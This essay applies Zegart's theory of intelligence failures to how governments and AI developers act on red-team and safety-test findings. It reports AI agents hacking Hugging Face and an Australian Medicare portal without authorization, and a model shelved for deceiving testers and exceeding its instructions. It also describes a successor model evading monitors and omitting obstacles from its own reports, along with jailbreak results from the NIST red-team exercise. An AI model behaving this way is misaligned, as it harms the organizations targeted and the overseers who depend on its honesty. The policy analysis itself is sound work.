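Self-interest explains why officials resisted changes that would have helped the government as a whole. In the late 1990s the CIA's director, George Tenet, who was also nominally in charge of the other intelligence agencies, required officers to work in a second agency before promotion to the senior ranks. Every agency, including the CIA, ignored the requirement. A defence intelligence official told Zegart that only 3% of the candidates for promotion there had met it. "We ignored it," the official said. "What was the downside? Nothing." Presidents had little reason to step in, since reorganizing intelligence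 wins few votes and would have meant a fight with the Pentagon.

The fragmented structure of government gave opponents several chances to stop reform. CIA directors before George Tenet controlled less than 20% of the intelligence budget, and the secretary of defence controlled nearly all the rest. In 1996 the chairmen of both congressional intelligence committees proposed to give the director more power over the other agencies. The Pentagon lobbied against their bills, which also had to get through the committees that oversee the military. The House bill never reached a vote of the full chamber. The Senate bill became law with little left in it except four new management posts, and by 2004 the government had filled only two of them.

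The CIA must have faced serious obstacles inside the agency as well as opposition from outside, because it did no better with changes it could make without Congress or the Pentagon. Of the 23 recommendations of this kind, 21 (91%) led to no action, compared with 79% of the whole set. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but if outside opposition were the main obstacle, the CIA should have done better with these changes.

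It is harder to say how much each cause contributed. All three were present throughout the decade, so by themselves they can't explain why some reforms succeeded. For example, the CIA and the FBI did agree to exchange senior counterterrorism officials, although insiders called this the "hostage exchange program". Zegart had hoped to compare agencies that adapted well with ones that adapted badly, but the officials she asked said none had adapted particularly well. Her theory is plausible, but it is difficult to test without a clear success for comparison.

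### From reform proposals to test findings

Zegart counted 268 recommendations for reform. An official can accept that a problem exists but have good reasons to reject the recommended remedy, so we can't treat each recommendation as a discounted test finding.

The book's closest example of a test result is a classified internal review of the FBI's ability to fight terrorism, which gave all 56 field offices failing grades. The FBI completed the review only weeks before the attacks, so we can't learn much from how it responded.

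A better parallel is the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers. In January 2000 the CIA watched him meet other al-Qaeda members in Malaysia. It learned his full name and passport number, and that he had a visa to enter the United States. This information was specific and credible, and the CIA could have acted on it simply by asking the State Department to put him on its watch list. It did not do so until August 23, 2001, nineteen days before the attacks, when al-Mihdhar was already in the country.

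No one was assigned to act on the information about al-Mihdhar, though no one seems to have decided he was harmless. The CIA had no regular procedure for putting terrorists on the watch list and no formal training in it, and one employee told investigators that even the bin Laden unit was not obliged to do it. The FAA red team's findings often went unassigned in the same way.

Tenet's own conviction did not solve this problem. In December 1998 he wrote a memo declaring that the intelligence agencies were at war with bin Laden and should spare no people or money. Only a handful of agency heads received it. The head of the National Security Agency thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies. Tenet believed the warning and said so publicly, but he did not make a particular office responsible for a particular task.

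### Rovner and Long's criticism

Joshua Rovner and Austin Long challenged Zegart's account in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), a published exchange with her about an earlier article. They objected that she assumed, without justification, that agencies need to reorganize when threats change, and that she favoured centralization whatever the circumstances. They also disputed that the September 11 attacks resulted from a failure to adapt. They argued that the agencies had accurately warned of the terrorist threat in general and had given good warning of the coming attacks, so September 11 was "a national failure" rather than an intelligence failure.

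Zegart offers a partial defence in her book, published the following year. She points out that the calls for reorganization came from twelve studies written before the attacks, so she did not identify the need for change only in hindsight. On the quality of the warnings, she lists eleven chances to disrupt the plot that the CIA missed and twelve that the FBI missed. The CIA's briefing for President George W. Bush on August 6, 2001, covered bin Laden's determination to strike in the United States but left out the Phoenix memo, the meeting in Malaysia and al-Mihdhar's visa.

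Rovner and Long are right about the general warnings, and Zegart's own evidence supports them. Tenet told Congress in 1999 that there was "not the slightest doubt" that bin Laden was planning more attacks, and he gave similar warnings in each of the next two years. Their claim about the 9/11 attacks is much weaker, because Tenet admitted afterwards that the CIA "never penetrated the 9/11 plot". Airport and border officials cannot work out what to do from a warning that an attack is likely somewhere.

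Their objection to centralization is stronger. The CIA's director fully controlled the agency's own budget and staff, yet most of the reforms proposed for it went nowhere. Robert Mueller, who became director of the FBI a week before the attacks, had political support and felt great urgency. But in early 2005 the FBI's new electronic filing system was two years late, had cost $170 million and did not work. Putting one person in charge was evidently not enough in either agency. Al-Mihdhar could also have gone on the watch list without any reorganization, if a rule had required a named office to put him there.

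### The unpublished red-team report

Governments now receive the results of AI tests, so we can see whether Zegart's three causes apply to them too. In the best-known American case, about 40 AI researchers spent two days in October 2024 attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The AI safety company Humane Intelligence helped organize the exercise, which was part of the ARIA program run by the US standards agency NIST.

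The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarizes a Wired investigation, reports that the teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. They tested Meta's openly available model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a security product from Robust Intelligence. For instance, they got Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. They also tried out NIST's own framework of AI risks and reportedly found some of its categories too vague to be useful.

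The participants' report never came out. One of them confirms this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which says the report documented the weaknesses and the attacks they had used.

The reason the report was withheld is much less certain. Several people told Wired that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. But a former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, so the change of government may be only part of the explanation. One participant suspected hostility to anything connected with diversity and inclusion. Another theory is that the government had become more interested in whether AI could help people build weapons of mass destruction. The blog post offers no explanation beyond noting that it was January 2025. NIST and the Department of Commerce, which oversees it, declined to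 comment.

Self-interest, one of Zegart's three causes, fits these accounts best. An official who published the report would have risked annoying new superiors for very little gain. But the evidence comes mostly from unnamed people who disagree about the motive. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 later called for this kind of red-teaming, so the administration did not object to the method itself. But the same plan told NIST to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework that the exercise had used. A report based on the old framework could easily have been awkward to release.

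We also don't know that anyone discounted the findings. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the companies may have learned how their products failed and fixed them without a published report. The lack of a report hurt other developers more, since their models might have the same weakness in Gujarati. There was a good reason not to print 139 working attacks in full, but NIST could have published a summary without the details an attacker would need.

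A report that NIST published in November 2025 on an ARIA pilot test is easy to confuse with the missing one. The pilot used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones (NIST, 2025). Testers tried to make chatbots reveal the endings of television series, as a stand-in for leaking private or dangerous information. They also tried to get recipes with ingredients the user had ruled out, and confident but false travel advice. Seven annotators together assessed 508 conversations, and the example results refer to the products only as Applications A, B and C.

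The pilot mainly tested a new way to measure how well AI systems hold up in different settings. It may help future testers, but it does not replace a report on how named commercial products failed.

NIST still publishes some findings from adversarial tests. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has released lessons from a much larger contest in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Governments can also prompt improvements without publishing anything. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI improved its safeguards after joint testing with the UK AI Security Institute. These examples make a general policy of suppressing red-team results unlikely, but they don't explain what happened to the Arlington report.

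### The European Commission's new powers

NIST sets standards but cannot order a company to repair anything. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on transparency and risk reduction for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can investigate suspected violations and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a company with sales of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, enough to change the result of the cost rule for many repairs.

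Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents of summer 2026 as the first real test of these powers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the agents had hit any organization based in the EU.

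On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. Information about the plan comes from unnamed people familiar with the matter. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

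Part of the delay was legal, because the break-in at Hugging Face took place in mid-July, about three weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules. After that, the Commission took at least two months to send its questions. This is slow for an incident that OpenAI had already made public, but not obviously unreasonable for a new office preparing its first case. The questions suggest that the Commission still lacked basic facts about who had been affected.

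A more serious obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and these incidents happened during tests. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but much less for agents that break into another company's systems. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed whether the law reaches that far. If it does not, the Commission could believe everything the companies told it and consider the danger serious, yet have no power to act. Its inaction would then result from a gap in the law rather than from discounting the evidence.

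Zegart's theory gives some reason for optimism about the AI Office. The office is too new to have decades of fixed habits, and it can enforce the rules itself, whereas Tenet had to persuade a dozen other agencies to cooperate. If the office turns out to have the legal power to act and still drops the cases, something other than habit or lack of authority would have to explain it, perhaps what officials or governments stood to lose from a dispute with large American companies. No formal investigation is open yet, so there isn't enough evidence to judge.

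### The Medicare portal

Australia's government could not act on an AI incident in June 2026 because nobody had told it. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

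Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
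| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity and AI safety bodies find out | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

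For up to 54 of the 92 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach only when it went back over billions of evaluation and training runs, so this part of the delay came from the same weak monitoring that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days without telling Services Australia. It may have needed some of that time to check what the agent had taken, but it could have sent a short warning before finishing a full analysis.

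The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws, and the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and said there was no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Services Australia's cybersecurity team handled the report largely as it should have. By the following Monday, 14 September, staff were checking it and strengthening the system, well before the prime minister's office heard anything.

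The email contained two findings. One was that a Medicare website had a security flaw, and the people who received the email were the right people to fix it. The other was that an American company's AI agent had hacked a government system without anyone telling it to. This second finding mattered to the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute, but neither learned of it until the ninth day. Zegart's point about specialized offices fits this part of the delay well, because the team that received the email deals with website flaws and saw the email as a report of one.

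The Australian government showed little sign of discounting the breach. The messages show staff worrying about publicity if OpenAI announced the breach before the government was ready, but nobody seems to have argued that it was unimportant. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

A legal duty to report such incidents within a few days could have cut most of the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and said nothing. Better routing inside the government could have cut a few more. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

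## What AI developers do when a model reaches a danger threshold

The European Commission has not yet opened a formal case under its new powers, so AI developers still largely decide for themselves what to do when tests indicate that a model is dangerous. They wrote their safety frameworks to settle this before a model is finished and every week of delay costs money.

### From a test score to a release

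Under a framework, the developer tests a model, compares the results with a capability threshold, adds the safeguards that the threshold requires, and then decides whether to release the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has committed not to release a model rated High in any area the framework covers until it has put safeguards in place.

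In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) counts a model as High if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself. OpenAI used three sets of tests: hacking contests, attacks on flaws in web applications, and attacks across simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It completed 12 of 15 scenarios on the simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

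The company had to use its own judgment even to read these scores. It counted a network scenario as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 attempts. A model with only a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass such a scenario more often than not:

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

That rule is sensible for a dangerous ability, since a real attacker can also try again, but a stricter rule could have produced a lower rating. OpenAI also considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The model had solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, an outside security lab. OpenAI could have cited that result to avoid the High label, but it applied the label because it "cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was that capable.

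The safeguards included training the model to refuse harmful requests, a monitor that blocks dangerous prompts and answers, and identity checks for people who often use the riskier abilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, then found that these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though no test score determines what is sufficient. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy "make the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next.

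### Six jailbreaks that did not stop the release

OpenAI's red teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, defined here as methods that got forbidden content past the monitor on all six test requests. Of their 21 submissions, six worked completely and 14 worked in part. OpenAI promised to fix these jailbreaks but decided they were "not blocking", given their nature and the other layers of protection.

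OpenAI took the results as evidence that getting past the monitor requires a lot of effort. The average was about 229 hours per complete jailbreak, but that is a poor guide to how long a skilled attacker would need. OpenAI noted that more skilled groups succeeded faster, and the UK AI Security Institute built a universal jailbreak in about ten hours.

The details of the institute's attack offer a better argument for OpenAI's decision. The attack reached a success rate of 77.8% only when the testers could try each request up to 200 times. If all the requests were equally hard, the chance of success on a single try would be under 1%:

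1 − 0.222^(1/200) ≈ 0.0075

An attacker who typically fails a hundred times before succeeding gives OpenAI many chances to notice and suspend the account. So OpenAI was plausibly justified, at least in rejecting the idea that the jailbreaks should delay the release. But the public explanation is one sentence long, and as of release day OpenAI had promised fixes but had not reported a retest.

### The missing safeguards

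OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against the model itself misbehaving when the company uses it internally, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Critics were more concerned about these safeguards, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

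OpenAI replied that its framework did not require them for this model. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model with High cyber capability needed them. It had meant to require them only when a model has that capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts agreed.

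Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks alone.

OpenAI's condition makes technical sense, because a model that loses track of its work after an hour would have trouble copying itself out of the company or quietly sabotaging a research project. But OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, and some evidence in its own card suggested that the model had it. OpenAI wrote that the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers at CAISI saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of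 analysis.

OpenAI also used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High for cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking the dangerous kind of autonomy because it had no evidence of it. If OpenAI had applied the first, more cautious standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading of the rule.

On sabotage tests run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest on what a model is unable to do. The tasks were short and Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage, so the results are weak evidence of what it would do unprompted. As partial protection, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months. It had seen little sign of misalignment, but conceded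 that checking after the fact would not be an adequate internal safeguard.

OpenAI said the rule was unclear. But it announced its reading only when the rule was about to apply, and that reading spared it the extra work. Internal documents from before the tests could show whether it had always understood the rule that way. Its handling of the autonomy evidence looks more like discounting, because it treated a gap in its testing as a reassuring result.

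The dispute could have legal consequences, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and bars misleading statements about compliance. Penalties could reach millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company can adopt any plan and change it later, as long as it doesn't break the plan or lie about it.

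That design gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" for its legal obligations, and Calvin objects that it is weaker than the company's main policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the arrangement is necessary for flexibility, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

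### July and August at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in in July reopened the argument, because OpenAI's agents had now acted on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Johnston asking where the safeguards were now. The break-in involved later, more capable models, so it can't show whether the February release broke the rule. But OpenAI could hardly use its February defence for the later models. It might still argue that the rule covers large-scale internal deployment and that running a test isn't deployment.

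Calvin and Johnston also thought the models had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The framework then commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

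Johnston acknowledged that it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough to meet the definition, which refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

OpenAI's internal tests suggested that Astra, a different unreleased model, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. On 7 August the company announced that it was pausing internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. On 18 August it said that Astra work would stay paused until staff moved it to more secure systems. It also described a new monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour.

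Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models meant for release, and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI said the measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a test result can stop valuable work, even when the result is only possibly Critical. It is less clear how much the threshold itself contributed, because the pause came less than three weeks after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when the company was under heavy scrutiny and had ordinary security reasons to slow down. By 18 August the pause covered what Axios calls a "significant number" of workloads, which may be less than the complete halt the framework describes.

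At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. The February dispute showed that clearer wording would help. But a company that rewrites a threshold just as its models reach it can also use the change to make the threshold less restrictive. OpenAI could address that concern by publishing Astra's rating under both the old and new wording. Openly changing a rule for a stated reason isn't discounting, but a weaker rule can have the same effect on the next finding.

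### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 tied levels of capability to required safeguards. If the company could not provide the safeguards in time, the policy required it "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer). Anthropic had never had to stop training under the policy when it dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

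Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. One was that thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't establish that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

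Another reason was politics. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but policymakers had become more interested in competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the requirements for later models on its own. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state-level hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have written easier requirements for these models, but thought this would undermine the policy's intent.

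The new policy also includes the argument that if one developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies will set the pace and the developer that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much it changes what rivals do. Suppose, for illustration, that four developers each create a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, or about 4% in total. If one pauses, the total falls to 3%, unless the pause makes the other three more dangerous. They would have to become a third riskier, at 1.33% each, to cancel the benefit. If the developer that pauses is much safer than the rest and creates only a 0.4% risk, the total starts at 3.4%, and a rise of about 13% in the others' risk would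 be enough:

3.4% / 3 ≈ 1.13%

Anthropic's argument is therefore most convincing if Anthropic is unusually safe and strongly influences its competitors. Both conditions are hard for outsiders to check, and any developer could make the same argument about itself. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

Critics objected that a promise to stop is worth little if the company can withdraw it before having to stop. Williams and Freund confirm in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy contained a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded nobody should rely on any AI company's safety promises. When Calvin raised the change again in October, Amodei also defended it as necessary for flexibility.

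Anthropic gave reasons for this policy change and was not setting aside a particular finding. But the change made later findings less binding. The old policy could require the company to stop if a result was above a threshold. Under version 3.0, the company puts that result in a risk report, and its leaders decide whether the benefits justify continuing.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework makes its firmest promises conditional on what competitors are doing, whereas some other frameworks let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does. These promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as ones that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

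| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
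| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation it said it was preparing for. One such rival is enough to release it from the duty to match careful rivals. Anthropic also expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether a careless rival is close behind.

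The policy places some limits on this reasoning. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models make its own risks matter less, it has to set out the comparison in its risk report. The chief executive must then approve the report, and so must the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Others can check a written comparison, but if every developer cites its competitors, they could all weaken their safeguards without anyone disputing a test result.

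### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic published its second risk report in August. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk ratings for both misalignment and known types of chemical and biological weapons. It raised the weapons rating after disclosing a gap in its filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A developer can therefore add the safeguards its policy calls for and still miss a gap in them for most of a year.

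In an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's misalignment rating. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

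The reviewers accepted Anthropic's rating but not much of its case for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company would probably catch or limit serious harm. If the rating depends mostly on the models' limited abilities, it will become harder to defend as the models improve. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognize tests more often, than it believes.

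Anthropic claimed more support for its conclusion than it had, but none of this shows that it discounted a finding. It had raised its own estimate of the risk, and METR's best guess was no higher. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026), but these reviewers did not have that access.

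METR's next assessment used much more inside information and examined whether AI was dangerously speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because models should reach an early warning threshold before they become dangerous. But OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when it could not rule that rating out, and by that standard Anthropic should treat its threshold as crossed.

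Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic gave the evidence too little weight. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated AI research since its February report, which makes the two reports harder to compare.

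Nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks well. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who researches risks from AI, argues that there are no settled methods for testing whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Greater access would let METR check Anthropic's evidence more thoroughly, but it would not provide the missing methods.

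## What makes organizations act on findings

Organizations sometimes act on what testers find, even when the tests are imperfect. The best-known cases are a poor guide to how often this happens, because most of them became known through a disaster. If the space shuttle Challenger had landed safely, few people outside NASA would have heard of its O-rings.

### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose, for illustration, that testers in each of two industries report 1,000 serious weaknesses:

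| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 900 | 200 |
| Ignored | 100 | 800 |
| Disasters caused by an ignored weakness | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an ignored weakness led to disaster | 2% | 0.25% |

Someone who studied only the disasters would find two in each industry, each following an ignored warning. They could not tell from these cases that one industry repaired 90% of its weaknesses and the other 20%, or that ignoring a weakness was eight times as dangerous in the industry that repaired more.

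Knowing the outcome also distorts how we judge each warning. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, told some of them how it had ended, and asked how likely each possible ending was. Those who were told an ending rated it more likely than those who weren't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Investigators have the same problem when they judge how clear a warning was after a disaster has happened.

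A better method is to list findings when testers make them and track all of them, whatever happens next. GAO did this with the nine TSA vulnerabilities. Zegart did it only in part. Her twelve studies came before the September 11 attacks, but she chose the agencies after they had failed.

### How often organizations repair what testers find

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, keeps a list of this kind. From 2019 to 2021 it reported 376 flaws to software makers, including Google, and gave them 90 days before publishing the details. By early 2022 the makers had fixed 351 of the flaws (93%), declined to fix 14 (4%) and left 11 open.

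The Pentagon program, at the other extreme, had corrected 1 of 20 known weaknesses. Neither rate is typical, because GAO chose the Pentagon program as a striking example and Project Zero mostly reports specific coding errors, which a software maker can fix once and then send the fix to every user. Retraining airport screeners or changing a weapon is much harder. Project Zero also had no comparison group without a deadline, so its figures don't show how much the deadline helped.

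An experiment from 2014 gives better evidence of cause and effect. About three weeks after news broke of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read a server's memory, Durumeric and colleagues looked for servers that were still vulnerable. They warned a randomly chosen group of the operators and held back the warning from the rest. Just over a week later, about 40% of the warned group had patched, compared with about 27% of the others. The warning alone therefore raised the patching rate by almost half, though most warned operators still hadn't patched.

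AI developers rarely publish enough for anyone to calculate how often they act on findings. Even a low rate wouldn't prove discounting, since some findings deserve to be set aside. OpenAI was plausibly right to set findings aside when it released GPT-5.3-Codex despite six complete jailbreaks.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a clearer example, from the company's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so instead of relying on that score, it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. OpenAI accepted this unwelcome result and rated Astra Critical for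 cyber capability.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it had scrapped the update's release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

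OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away in response to findings from alignment tests, which are easy to discount. This was easier because the company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so waiting did it less harm than it would have with no new product, and because it was under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in. We can't tell whether it would have done the same under less scrutiny.

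The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the internal Safety Advisory Group recommend safeguards, but the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. If OpenAI followed that procedure here, the leaders who stopped the release could also have approved it.

OpenAI then released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes its system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its own work. It also showed more signs of recognizing tests and was better at evading monitors in some tests.

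Those comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the new model was less deceptive than the one OpenAI had shelved. Mowshowitz argues that only matching the older model means losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. Using the last released model as the standard also carries some risk. NASA did something similar when it judged each new case of O-ring damage against the damage it had already accepted.

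### Repairs after government tests

In 2025, US government researchers found flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic had missed. CyberScoop reports that two of them were in OpenAI's agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer and log in to websites. OpenAI's engineers at first thought these were "useless" to an attacker because of other safeguards. The researchers then combined the two flaws with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts.

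The engineers first raised a kind of realism objection, which was reasonable for each flaw considered alone, since neither was enough by itself. The testers responded by building the complete attack. If they had reported the two flaws separately, the fixes might have remained a low priority. OpenAI said at the time that it fixed both within one business day of the report.

Government testers found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its whole safeguard system instead of patching the one weakness. The restructuring was expensive, but a patch might have stopped only the exact attack the testers had used.

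In both cases, the company decided whether and how to fix the flaws. The institutes' advantage was their access to internal material. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute models with no guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal policy guidance. It is less clear how anyone checked the results, since CyberScoop describes no retest of the agent or of Anthropic's new safeguards.

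### A named owner and a deadline

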